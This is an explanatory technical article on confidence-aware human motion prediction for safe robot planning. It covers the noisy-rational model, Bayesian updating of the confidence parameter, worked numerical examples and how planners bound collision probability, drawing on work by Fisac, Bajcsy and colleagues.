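# Confidence-aware human motion prediction for safe robot planning

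## How robots predict where a person will walk

Human motion prediction is the part of a robot's software that estimates where nearby people will be over the next few seconds. The robot's planner uses the estimate to choose a path that stays clear of them. Confidence-aware prediction methods also check, while the person is walking, how well the forecasting model fits the observed motion, and widen the forecast when the fit is poor.

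*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) develops its approach around one small example. A quadcopter has to cross a room while a person walks to a spot whose position is already in the drone's software. The person swerves around a coffee spill on the direct line to that spot. The spill isn't on the drone's map, so the software has no information that explains the swerve, and the person may now be heading into the drone's path.

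In the example, the drone may fly anywhere in a box 3.66 m on each side and 2 m high, at up to 0.25 m/s along each axis. It must stay out of a 0.3 m square centred on the person, whatever its altitude, so it cannot fly overhead. The person's state is their position on the floor, given by two coordinates, and an action is a step in some direction. The motion model links the two by assuming that at any moment the person either stands still or walks at about 1 m/s. Fisac and colleagues also assume that the person does not react to the drone, so the drone alone is responsible for keeping them apart.

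### The noisy-rational model

The motion model describes how a person can move. To predict which movements are likely, the software also uses a goal set, a finite list of destinations the person may be heading for. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grocery store, where the goal set is the locations of the items for sale.

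For each goal, the software scores every possible step by its Q-value: the value, under the model, of taking that step now and acting optimally afterwards. In the drone example value is simply distance with a minus sign. If the person stands at x, takes the step u and is heading for the goal g, then

Q(x, u; g) = −(length of u) − (distance from x + u to g).

A step straight towards the goal wastes nothing and gets the highest score among the possible moves. A step to the side costs just as much effort and leaves more distance to cover. The noisy-rational model turns these scores into probabilities:

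P(u | x; β, g) = exp(β Q(x, u; g)) / Σ exp(β Q(x, u′; g)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available steps u′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. Better steps are more likely, but no step is impossible.

The coefficient β sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. If a person 3 m from the goal takes a one-metre step in one of eight evenly spaced directions, the formula gives the following probabilities for each direction.

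| Direction of the step | Q-value | β = 0.05 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | −3.00 | 13.2% | 29.1% | 96.4% |
| 45° off, to either side | −3.40 | 12.9% each | 19.5% each | 1.8% each |
| 90° off, to either side | −4.16 | 12.4% each | 9.1% each | under 0.001% each |
| 135° off, to either side | −4.77 | 12.1% each | 4.9% each | under 0.001% each |
| Straight back | −5.00 | 11.9% | 3.9% | under 0.001% |

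At β = 0 the scores have no effect, and each of the eight directions has a probability of 1/8. As β grows without limit, the probability of the best step approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues chose β = 0.05 to represent a robot with very low confidence in its model and β = 10 to represent one with very high confidence. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the Q-values. Here β multiplies a distance in metres, so if the software measured in centimetres, β would have to be one hundred times smaller to produce the same behaviour.

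Most researchers call β the rationality coefficient and take a low value to mean that the person is erratic. Fisac and colleagues use the same formula but interpret β as model confidence, a measure of how well the robot's model fits what the person is doing.

### Where the formula comes from

*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Bajcsy, 2019) traces the model to a choice rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. The noisy-rational formula has this property because dividing one probability by another cancels their shared denominator. At β = 1, the person in the table is about 7.4 times as likely to step forward as to step back, and this ratio would stay the same if the model allowed sixteen directions instead of eight.

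That property is also a weakness when options are similar. *LESS is More* (2020) points out that Luce had discrete and clearly different options in mind, but walking routes are often nearly identical. Suppose a person can pass an obstacle by one route on the left or one equally good route on the right. The formula gives each route a probability of 0.5. If the model instead lists three almost identical routes on the right, each of the four routes gets 0.25, so the predicted chance of going left halves although nothing about the person has changed. *LESS is More* proposes a correction that accounts for the similarity between routes.

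Cognitive scientists extended the model from choice in general to movement towards a goal. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) proposed that an observer has a model of how goals produce actions, and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the actions. Their model of action was the exp(βQ) rule with a penalty proportional to path length. They showed 16 people short animations of "aliens" moving among obstacles towards one of three marked goals, and asked which goal seemed most likely. A version of the model in which the goal can change along the way had a correlation of up to 0.98 with people's ratings. A version with one fixed goal, which must treat every detour as noise, reached 0.83. In a second experiment, a new group of 16 judged in retrospect what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point on its path, and the correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal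 version and 0.60 for the fixed-goal version.

These are strong correlations, but they concern how people interpret the movement of animated figures, which is a different matter from how people walk. They do suggest that noise around a single fixed goal is a poor explanation of a detour, and the coffee spill is exactly such a case. Baker and colleagues also charge the agent a cost for standing still. The drone example has no such charge. A pause there costs nothing and leaves 3 m to go, so its Q-value is −3, and the formula rates stopping as exactly as likely as the direct step. (The table leaves pauses out.)

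Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, applied the idea to robots that share space with pedestrians. They too assumed that people move efficiently towards destinations, but they learned the cost of crossing different parts of an environment from recorded behaviour. Because the learned costs depend on features of the surroundings rather than particular coordinates, the predictor still works after someone moves the furniture, or in another building. They derived it using the principle of maximum entropy, which selects, from all the probability distributions that match certain observed facts about behaviour, the one that assumes the least beyond them. This leads to the same exponential form.

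A derivation of this kind makes the formula a sensible default, but does not show that it describes people accurately. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that noisy rationality cannot cover all the ways people depart from optimal action, and that richer models of bounded rationality are necessary.

Most recent predictors learn directly from recordings of people walking, without an explicit goal model. How much this helps a robot is unclear, even when the predictors score well on benchmarks. In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) had 80 people build block towers in a cramped workspace while a robot moved among them, under five conditions ranging from no prediction to a transformer network. The usual measure of accuracy, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, did not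 reliably predict how well the robot navigated or how people felt about it. The noisy-rational model also remains in use. Lu and colleagues value it because it needs no training data, only the person's past positions and a few mild assumptions, such as a list of possible goals.

### From single steps to a forecast

Planning requires more than a prediction of the person's next step, so the planner uses an occupancy forecast, which gives the probability that the person is at each location at each future time step. The software usually stores this forecast as a grid over the floor. At the start, all the probability is in the cell where the person is standing. The formula divides it among the neighbouring positions, with one share for each possible step. For the next time step, the software applies the formula again from every position that received a share and adds up the probabilities that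 reach the same cell. The resulting forecast is a narrow streak along the direct route to the goal when β is high, and a broad patch around the person's current position when β is low.

If the goal set contains several goals, the software makes a forecast for each and weights it by that goal's current probability. Those probabilities come from the same backwards reasoning that Baker and colleagues described, in which a goal gains weight after each observed step if it made that step more likely than the other goals did. How much weight it gains depends strongly on β. Suppose two equally probable goals are each 3 m away, in opposite directions. One step straight towards the first multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(2β), which is 1.1 at β = 0.05, 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 10. At β = 10, a single step therefore makes the software almost certain that the person is heading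 for the first goal, even if they are going to neither.

The forward reachable set dispenses with goals and probabilities. It contains all the states a person could occupy at a future time under a given set of allowed actions. For someone who can walk in any direction at a fixed top speed, Bajcsy's illustration is a disc whose radius is speed multiplied by time. At 1 m/s that means 1 m after one second and 3 m after three. (The mathematics becomes harder once the allowed actions depend on what the robot has observed, and the section on reachable sets takes it up.)

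An occupancy forecast with β near zero is much tighter than this disc, and so less cautious, because random steps mostly cancel each other out. After four one-metre steps in random directions, a person is typically 2 m from the starting point, while a person who walks steadily towards a door covers 4 m. The forecast includes positions 4 m away but gives them very little probability.

### Too narrow or too wide

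Misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters describes what the person is doing. The coffee spill is one example, because no choice of goal or β can represent something on the floor to avoid. Misspecification also occurs when the person's destination is missing from the goal set. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2019) uses a particularly simple example in which the robot's model contains two goals and the person walks straight ahead between them.

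The noisy-rational model gives every step some probability at any finite β, but at β = 10 a sidestep at right angles to the route has a probability below one in 100,000. A planner that tolerates even a tiny risk will then treat the floor beside the route as free, which is how a narrow forecast leads to collisions. When Fisac and colleagues simulated the spill scenario with β fixed at a high value, the drone held its course and came dangerously close to the person.

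Guarding against every possible motion avoids this error but can leave the robot with no plan that counts as safe. In the drone's room, the two most distant corners are about 5.2 m apart, so within 5.2 seconds the person's reachable set covers the entire floor from any starting point. The drone needs almost 15 seconds to cross the room, so no plan for the whole crossing can stay outside the set.

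In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) studied the general form of this failure, known as the freezing (or frozen) robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless evasive manoeuvres, even though a workable path usually exists. One cause is that a standard tracking filter that assumes constant velocity adds uncertainty at each predicted step, because it has no new measurements to correct it. In a crowd, people's possible positions soon cover every gap. Evasive manoeuvres can also be dangerous. In one run in a Caltech dining hall, the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

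Trautman also showed that predicting each individual better does not remove the problem. Even if the planner has every person's exact path, a group walking shoulder to shoulder leaves no opening, so the robot goes around them although they would have let it through. In that case the planner lacks a model of how people make room, which is a separate issue from the width of the forecast.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a choice between efficient motion, which depends on accurate predictions, and worst-case planning, which it calls a known cause of freezing in dense crowds. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) tested a planner that steers around the areas pedestrians are likely to enter. The planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of trials in which the robot ran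 out of time rose from 7% in sparse crowds to 59% in dense ones, because the predicted areas left few good routes and the robot waited for the space to clear. The baseline planner chose paths that were clear of the pedestrians' current positions. Its success rate fell from 78% to 18% over the same range, and collisions accounted for most of its failures in dense crowds.

The drone example shows a milder form of the same drawback. With β fixed at a low value, the simulated drone made large detours to keep away from the person.

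## Estimating confidence in the model while the person moves

Fisac and colleagues estimate β from the person's steps during the flight, so they don't have to choose between a forecast that is too narrow and one that is too wide. Steps that were likely under the noisy-rational model raise the estimate and narrow the occupancy forecast, and unlikely steps do the opposite.

### What β measures

Treating β as a measure of rationality is odd, because a low β would then mean that someone stepping around the coffee spill was irrational. The sidestep is sensible, but it has a poor Q-value. Under this interpretation, a designer who expects people to be fairly rational can pick a fairly high β and keep it.

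Model confidence describes how well a particular model currently fits one person's motion. The fit can change halfway across a room, so the software has to keep updating its estimate of β, the confidence parameter. On a personal website, Sylvia Herbert, one of the 2018 paper's authors, gives the example of a bee that flies into the room. The person may still be going to the same place, but their destination no longer helps much in predicting their next few steps. *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes β more neutrally, as a single parameter that governs the variance of the motion model.

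Estimating β, a single number, is much easier than correcting the model directly, for example by adding the spill to the map. The robot may have no sensor that can detect the spill, and a few steps are too little data to learn a richer model without overfitting, or mistaking chance details of those steps for a lasting pattern. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives β the same meaning for robot arms that learn a task from a person who demonstrates it or physically corrects the arm's motion.

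### From two positions to a new belief

The robot's sensors measure the person's position, but the formula requires the step they took. The motion model adds a step to a position to get the next position, so Fisac and colleagues recover the step by subtracting one measured position from the next. The software then matches the result to one of the actions on its list.

The cameras that Fisac and colleagues used recorded positions about 235 times a second. Someone walking at 1 m/s moves only about 4 mm between recordings, so a measurement error of a few millimetres could make a forward movement look like a sideways one. It is therefore safer to compare positions recorded further apart in time.

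Next the software updates its belief, which is a list of probabilities, one for each candidate value of β. It does this with Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x; β, g) b(β) / Σ P(u | x; β′, g) b(β′).

Here b(β) is the probability of β before the step, and P(u | x; β, g) is the probability, under the noisy-rational formula, of the observed step u from position x when the goal is g. The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate values β′ and makes the new probabilities add up to one. A value of β gains probability if it made the observed step more likely than the other values did on average.

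In principle β can be any number from zero upwards, but updating over a continuous range would be too slow for a robot in motion. Fisac and colleagues found that about ten values on a logarithmic scale were enough to improve clearly on a fixed β. A logarithmic scale keeps the ratio between neighbouring values constant, which suits β because going from 0.1 to 1.1 changes the forecast a great deal, while going from 10 to 11 hardly changes it. Later implementations have worked with five values, and *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses only two, one high and one low. Lu and colleagues instead speed up the Bayesian inference by running it on specialised hardware.

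### A worked example

Suppose the person's goal is 4 m straight ahead and they can take a one-metre step forwards, backwards, left or right. The software considers three values of β (0.1, 1 and 10) and starts with a probability of one third for each. The noisy-rational formula then gives these probabilities for the first step:

| Step | Q-value | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | −4.00 | 27.7% | 56.0% | 99.997% |
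| Sideways (each side) | −5.12 | 24.8% | 18.2% | 0.0013% |
| Away from the goal | −6.00 | 22.7% | 7.6% | under 0.000001% |

If the person steps to the left, the software multiplies each of the three probabilities in the "sideways" row by one third and divides the results by their sum. After this single step, the belief is 57.6% for β = 0.1, 42.4% for β = 1 and 0.003% for β = 10, which practically rules out the highest value.

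If the person had stepped towards the goal instead, the belief would be 15.1%, 30.5% and 54.4%. Confidence rises only moderately because a step towards the goal is also quite likely when β is low. A sideways step is much stronger evidence. It multiplies the odds of β = 1 against β = 10 by about 13,700, while a step towards the goal multiplies the odds of β = 10 against β = 1 by only 1.8.

This asymmetry makes recovery slow. Suppose the person takes one step to the left and then walks straight towards the goal. For simplicity, assume every step has the probabilities in the table, although they would change a little as the person got closer. It then takes 17 direct steps before β = 10 has more than half of the belief again. The goal is only 4 m away, so the person would arrive long before that.

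### Letting old observations fade

Fisac and colleagues deal with this by treating β as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, a model in which something unobserved can change at random from one time step to the next and affects what the sensors record. Between observations, the software moves the belief slightly back towards equal probabilities. A simple way to do so is

b(β) → (1 − ε) b(β) + ε/N,

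where N is the number of candidate values and ε is the chance that β has been redrawn at random since the last step. This step is called smoothing. It gives recent observations more weight than old ones.

With ε = 10% and three candidate values, every value has a probability of at least 3.3% before each new observation. That is about a thousand times what the sidestep left for β = 10, and it makes a large difference to the recovery:

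| Observation | Belief in β = 10, no smoothing | Belief in β = 10, 10% smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first step | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| One step sideways | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 1st step towards the goal | 0.008% | 8.0% |
| 2nd | 0.02% | 20.9% |
| 3rd | 0.04% | 37.0% |
| 4th | 0.07% | 53.4% |
| 5th | 0.13% | 67.2% |
| 10th | 2.3% | 92.4% |
| 17th | 58.2% | 94.3% |

Slow recovery mainly delays the drone, because it keeps more distance than it needs to. But smoothing also makes the software cautious sooner when someone who has been walking predictably stops doing so. Without smoothing, ten direct steps make β = 0.1 so improbable that it would need 23 sideways steps to overtake β = 1. With 10% smoothing, one sidestep cuts the probability of β = 10 from 94% to 0.05% and raises that of β = 0.1 to 46%.

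Smoothing limits how confident the robot can become in the model. With ε = 10%, the belief in β = 10 levels off at about 94% however directly the person walks, and with ε = 50% it would level off at about 72%. At 94%, the remaining doubt raises the predicted chance of a step to the left to 1.1%, compared with 0.0013% when β is fixed at 10. Smoothing also helps when the robot loses sight of the person, because the belief then drifts back to equal probabilities. At 10% per step, about half of the old belief is gone after seven steps.

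A related calculation by Bansal and colleagues suggests how long recovery can take. It allowed only two possibilities, that the person walks straight ahead with little variation or that they move in random directions, and it started with a 90% belief in random motion. If the person walked perfectly straight, the belief in straight walking would take 3.2 seconds to reach 90%. If they kept veering 15° to one side, which the analysis still counted as a plausible way of walking straight, it would take 11.2 seconds. At 1 m/s, a person crosses the drone's 3.66 m room in less than four seconds, so in the slower case they would have crossed it before the robot regained its confidence.

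### From the belief to a forecast

The forecast itself repeats one calculation for each future time step. For a given β, the probability that the person is at position x′ at time τ + 1 is

P(x′ at τ + 1; β) = Σ P(u | x; β, g) P(x at τ; β),

where the sum runs over every combination of a position x and a step u that leads to x′. The software completes a forecast in this way for each candidate β and then averages the forecasts, using the current belief as weights:

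P(x at τ) = Σ b(β) P(x at τ; β).

In the worked example, the averaged forecast initially gives a 61% chance of a step towards the goal and a 14% chance of a step to the left. After one observed sidestep, the same calculation for a person 4 m from the goal gives 40% and 22%. After one observed step towards the goal, it gives 76% and 9%.

The software averages whole forecasts rather than single steps, which affects the predicted probabilities. With equal belief in the three values, the chance that the first two steps both go towards the goal is about 46%. If the software averaged the step probabilities first and used that average at every time step, the chance would be about 38%. The first figure is higher because someone whose first step fits the model well will probably fit it well on the second step too.

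If the robot doesn't know the person's goal, it can keep a joint belief over the goal and β, and update that belief in the same way.

### A careless walker and a wrong model

The main conceptual objection to model confidence is that β cannot distinguish noise in the person's behaviour from errors in the model. For example, one person might drift left while reading a phone, and another might step left to avoid a spill. If both take the same step from the same position, Bayes' rule gives the same belief.

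Bobu and colleagues' illustrations show that unsteady movement and an aim missing from the model can both lower β. A person guides a robot arm as it carries a cup from a shelf to a table, and the software estimates what the person cares about. It can represent three aims: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. A flawless computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table produced the highest values of β. When a real person demonstrated the same aim less steadily, β was lower. It was lowest for a flawless demonstration of an aim the software could not represent, keeping the cup away from the person's body.

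Both unsteadiness and a missing aim reduced β, but the missing aim reduced it further. The probabilities assigned to the aims also helped distinguish the two cases. After the unsteady demonstration, the software still gave the right aim the highest probability, whereas after the demonstration with the missing aim, it spread probability almost evenly over all the aims in its model. A robot that tracks several walking goals could look for the same pattern, but these three illustrations don't establish how often it would hold.

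For the next step or so, the confusion does little harm, since the robot should give both walkers more room. Over several seconds, the random steps of a forecast with β near zero may still describe someone who is wandering about fairly well, but a person walking to a destination unknown to the robot will keep going in one direction. With four possible directions, the chance of four random steps all going left is 1 in 256, or about 0.4%. Fisac and colleagues let their planner accept a collision probability of up to 1%, so on this coarse grid it could route the drone through the spot where the person will be. Frequent replanning reduces the danger, because each new forecast starts from the person's latest position.

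Fisac and colleagues suggest using a drop in confidence as a cue to re-estimate the model's other parameters. This helps if the parameters are out of date, but if the person was only being careless, the software would be fitting its model to noise.

Bobu and colleagues also point out the opposite mistake: a person wants something the model doesn't include, but the model still fits their actions fairly well. Someone may walk straight towards a known goal for 2 m and then turn off through a door that isn't in the goal set. Every step before the turn raises β, so the forecast is narrowest just before the model fails. This is a more serious safety problem than confusing carelessness with model error, because the robot keeps less distance from the person. A method that estimates confidence only from past steps can't avoid this problem entirely.

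### Settings that change the estimate

The effect of β depends on the scale of the Q-values, so Bobu and colleagues fix the overall size of the weights in their cost function before comparing values of β.

Rescaling is harmless if the designer adjusts the candidate values to match, but otherwise it can remove the robot's caution altogether. If the software in the worked example measured distance in centimetres but kept the values 0.1, 1 and 10, they would act like 10, 100 and 1,000. After a sidestep, nearly all the belief would correctly go to the lowest value, but the forecast would still give the next step a 99.997% chance of going towards the goal.

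The length of a time step has a similar effect. If the software updates ten times a second, someone walking at 1 m/s moves 10 cm per update, and the differences between the Q-values shrink to about a tenth. At β = 10, the chance of a movement towards the goal is then only 54%, close to the 56% that β = 1 gave for one-metre steps. Each metre also produces ten updates, and Bayes' rule treats them as independent evidence although they may all belong to one detour. A designer who changes the update rate should therefore choose the candidate values and the smoothing rate again.

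The lowest value on the list limits how wide the forecast can become. Without β = 0.1 in the worked example, the belief after a sidestep would settle almost entirely on β = 1. The forecast would then still give a step towards the goal a 56% chance and a step away from it only 8%, however erratically the person went on to move. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* explicitly chooses the low value according to how much spread in the person's actions the robot should guard against when confidence is low. With just two values, though, the forecast can change abruptly as the belief moves from one to the other.

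The confidence estimate also depends on the list of actions. If the person in the example steps diagonally, at 45° to the goal, software with only four directions has to round the step to one of them. The belief in β = 10 is then 54% if the step is rounded to "forwards" and 0.003% if it is rounded to "left". With eight directions, the software can represent the diagonal step, and the belief is 6.8%. Coarse directions are a safety problem when the software rounds the start of a swerve to "forwards", because it then counts the swerve as evidence for the model.

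Using a finer set of directions also changes the result when no rounding is needed. With eight directions, one step straight towards the goal raises the belief in β = 10 to 69% instead of 54%. The person has more alternatives to the direct route, so taking it is stronger evidence.

In the drone example, standing still has the same Q-value as a step towards the goal, so it counts as evidence for the model. If a pause is added to the four directions, seeing the person stop raises the belief in β = 10 from 33% to 46%, even though they may have stopped because they remembered something and are about to turn round. A cost for standing still, like the one Baker and colleagues used, would remove this effect.

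### A fixed belief about the future

The forecast normally uses the current belief about β for its whole length. This is not quite consistent with the smoothing step, which assumes β may change at any time. At 10% smoothing, β has only a 59% chance of going five steps without being redrawn.

The inconsistency makes long forecasts too narrow when confidence is high. At the 94% ceiling from the worked example, the chance that the fifth future step goes left is 1.1% if the belief stays fixed. It would be 6.5% if the software continued the smoothing inside the forecast. This simplification is among the easiest in the method to correct, because the correction needs no new information about the person.

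Holding the belief fixed also ignores what the robot will learn from the person's next steps. Bansal and colleagues proposed a predictor that updates the belief after each possible step by the person in the forecast, and the updated belief determines which steps can follow.

A planner can make the opposite mistake by assuming it will learn faster than it does. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, studied this in simulations of a self-driving car turning left at a junction without traffic lights while an oncoming human driver either went straight or turned. The car's planner guarded against both possibilities for a set time, then prepared a separate plan for each, assuming the driver's goal would be clear by then. The planner held a belief about the driver's goal rather than β, but updated it with Bayes' rule and a noisy-rational model.

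When the planner allowed only a third of a second to identify the driver's intention, the results depended heavily on the initial belief. If that belief favoured the wrong manoeuvre, the smallest distance between the cars averaged −1.55 m, meaning they overlapped. Even with equal initial probabilities, the average was −0.76 m. Bajcsy and colleagues then calculated the longest time the software could need to reach 90% confidence in the driver's intention, and had the planner allow that much time. The smallest distance then averaged between 0.54 and 0.58 m for all the initial beliefs they tried. The car also ended closer to its goal, on average 2.3 to 5.3 m away, compared with 6.9 m for a car that guarded against both manoeuvres throughout.

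## Planning with a limit on the probability of collision

The robot still has to turn its occupancy forecast into a path. Fisac and colleagues treat the choice of path as a constrained optimisation problem. The planner looks for the cheapest plan that keeps the predicted probability of a collision under a fixed limit:

minimise Σ c(x_R, u_R)

subject to P(collision at any time step from t to T) ≤ P_th.

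Here x_R is the robot's planned position, u_R is its planned movement and c is the cost of one time step. The sum runs from the present time step t to the end of the plan at T. For the drone, c combines the length of the movement with a constant time penalty, which favors short, quick routes. The plan must also start at the drone's current position and respect its speed limit.

The collision threshold, P_th, is the highest predicted collision probability the planner accepts in a plan. Fisac and colleagues set it at 1%. A threshold of zero would bring back worst-case planning, because the noisy-rational model gives every step a person could take a nonzero probability. The acceptable risk depends on the setting, so they leave the exact value to the system's designer or operator.

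### Keeping the robot close to its plan

The planner treats the drone as a point that can change velocity instantly. A real drone has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and air currents push it about, so it may hit someone even when its planned path is clear. Designers often add a safety margin by rule of thumb. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes how to calculate a margin that is provably large enough.

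The calculation is a pursuit game. The planned point moves so as to get as far from the drone as possible, the wind works in its favour, and the drone tries to keep up. A real planner has no such aim, but a margin that holds against the worst possible plan also holds against every other plan. If r is the drone's state relative to the planned point, including its velocity and tilt, the value of the game is

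V(r) = max (over plans and wind) min (over the drone's controls) of the greatest distance between the two at any time.

As a simplified example, suppose a drone flies back and forth along a line without wind and can change its velocity by at most 1 m/s each second. The planned point moves at 0.5 m/s and can reverse instantly. The drone needs one second to reverse, and during that second its position relative to the point shifts by 0.5 m. It does best by following 25 cm behind the point. When the point reverses, the drone overshoots and ends up 25 cm behind it in the new direction. The margin is therefore 25 cm on each side. Doubling the planned speed quadruples the margin, so at 1 m/s it would be 1 m.

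The drone can stay within its margin because V, the greatest distance over all the time that remains, never rises as long as the drone plays optimally. V can't rise because the remaining time shrinks, and the greatest distance over part of a period can't exceed the greatest distance over the whole period. The tracking error bound is the set of relative states in which V has its lowest value, so a drone that starts inside it can always stay inside.

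The drone can use any controller until it reaches the edge of the bound, where it has to act optimally. There, the controller looks up the slope of V in a table and chooses the tilt and thrust that work best against the worst-case plan and wind. The table doesn't depend on the route, so the software can compute it before the flight.

Herbert and colleagues tested the method in a simulation of a quadcopter with ten state variables. The planned point could move at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and the wind could add up to 0.1 m/s. The bound was 0.81 m in each direction. In flight, a planning cycle took about 25 ms, of which the tracking controller took about 5 ms. All the obstacles stood still, so the planner could enlarge each one by 0.81 m.

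### The risk at a single moment

A moving person has no definite future position to enlarge. Fisac and colleagues therefore work out, for each planned position, where a person would have to be for a collision to be possible:

H(x_R) = all positions x_H at which a person would collide with a robot somewhere in the tracking error bound around x_R.

In the drone example, the bound is a box and H is a rectangle on the floor. The length of H in each direction is the 0.3 m side of the keep-out square plus the width of the box in that direction. If the box is 0.2 m wide in both directions, H is a square with sides of 0.5 m.

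By Proposition 1 of the 2018 paper, the probability of a collision at a given moment is at most the probability that the person is in H. This is because a collision can happen only when the person is in H. If the drone collides with a person at x_H, then at least one point in the drone's bound leads to a collision with a person at x_H, since the drone is somewhere in that bound. This is the condition for x_H to belong to H.

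But a person can be in H without touching the drone, because the drone may be on the other side of its bound. In the example, H covers 0.25 m² and the keep-out square only 0.09 m². If the forecast is roughly even over this area and the drone follows its plan closely, the true risk is about 36% of the calculated one.

A large bound makes the check much stricter. With a bound of 0.81 m in each direction, H would be 1.92 m wide and cover more than a quarter of the drone's floor.

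To check a planned position, the planner adds up the forecast probabilities inside H and compares the total with 1%. Planners that build a tree of possible positions at successive times can drop a position as soon as it fails the check, along with every route through it.

### The risk of a whole plan

The original constraint limits the probability of a collision at any time during the plan, which is

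1 − Π P(no collision at τ, given no collision before τ),

where the product runs over all time steps τ. The forecast doesn't contain these conditional probabilities. It gives a separate probability for each moment, without showing which positions belong to the same walk. With eight directions and ten steps there are already more than a billion possible walks.

Fisac and colleagues instead use the largest risk at any single moment:

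P(collision) ≈ max P(x_H is in H(x_R) at time τ).

The probability that the person enters H at some point during the plan is at least this figure and can be much higher, because it includes collisions at every moment, not just the most dangerous one. The table compares the rule with two alternatives when the risk at every moment is 1%. One treats the moments as independent, and the other, the union bound, adds up their risks to get the highest possible total.

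| Number of moments | Largest single risk | Independent moments | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% | 20% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 100% |

The right figure depends on how the risks are related. Suppose the drone hovers in a doorway for ten moments, and there is a 1% chance that someone is standing there the whole time. The total risk is 1%, which matches the largest-risk rule. Now suppose the drone flies past ten doors, and at each door there is a 1% chance that the person comes out just as the drone passes. The person can use only one door, so the risks add up to 10%. The largest-risk rule still gives 1%, so the planner accepts the flight.

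In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) explains that the group rejected independence because people and drones move continuously. If they aren't colliding now, they probably won't be a fraction of a second later. Assuming independence ignores this, and the estimated risk then grows with the number of checks even if the flight stays the same. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) points out that the estimate tends to 1 as the time steps get shorter, so almost every path appears to end in a collision.

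*Safe motion planning with environment uncertainty* (2023) also considers sums and products too conservative and argues for checking the limit at each point along the path. This is workable, but the 1% then no longer limits the probability of a collision during the flight.

De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023), in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, measured the difference in simulations of a robot among four pedestrians. The robot planned 4 seconds ahead in 20 steps. One planner limited the risk to 5% per pedestrian at each step, and its riskiest plan had a 12.7% chance of a collision. Some of the excess over 5% may come from combining the risks from four pedestrians rather than from combining risks over time. If the risks at the 20 steps were independent, a 5% risk at each would give a 64% chance of a collision. The measured 12.7% was much closer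 to the 5% limit for a single step, though about 2.5 times as high.

Their own planner draws 1,237 possible futures from the forecast, each with a complete path for every pedestrian, and looks for a plan that avoids collisions in practically all of them. A theorem then limits the risk of the whole plan to 5%, with 99% confidence. The highest risk they measured was 1.1%, so the method was cautious, but it limited the right quantity, the risk of the whole plan. Its main drawback is that it may need too many samples when the limit is about 0.5% or less.

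*Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) calculates both upper and lower bounds on the total risk. Its upper bounds are considerably tighter than the union bound, and calculating them is faster than sampling.

Bajcsy describes the exact calculation as equivalent to tracking exponentially many walks. But the noisy-rational model allows a shortcut, because for a given goal and β the person's next step depends only on their current position. The software can run the forecast forward alongside one candidate plan. At each time step, it removes the probability inside H and adds it to a running total. Removed probability is counted only once, so the final total is the probability that the person enters H at least once. The software then averages the totals over β and the goals.

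Ten time steps require only ten passes over the grid for each combination of β and goal. But the planner has to repeat the calculation for every candidate plan, whereas all plans can share an ordinary forecast. A sensible compromise would be to search with the fast rule and then calculate the exact total for the best plan.

Bajcsy calls the largest-risk rule a heuristic. The tracking margin makes the estimated risk at each moment too high, and taking only the largest makes the estimated total too low. Nothing ensures that these errors cancel out. In the earlier example, the true risk at each moment was about 0.36%, and ten such moments could still add up to 3.6%. Fisac and colleagues write in the introduction to the 2018 paper that the method guarantees collision-free flight with arbitrarily high probability. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues write more accurately in the 2020 journal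 article that this is true "to a good approximation".

All the rules that check separate moments also miss collisions between those moments, as *Real-Time Stochastic Kinodynamic Motion Planning via Multiobjective Search on GPUs* (2016) notes. With one-second steps, someone walking at 1 m/s could pass through the 0.5 m square between two checks.

### Replanning as a correction

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is optimistic, but they argue that the drone keeps receiving new forecasts and can change course before a collision if the estimated risk of its plan rises.

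De Groot and colleagues' results partly support this reply. Their simulated robot replanned 20 times a second, and even with the 5% limit, its smallest distance from the four pedestrians averaged 13 cm. Checks of single moments are most accurate for the immediate future, so they improve as the robot gets closer to someone. However, the forecasts in these simulations matched how the pedestrians moved, and a real robot's forecasts may not.

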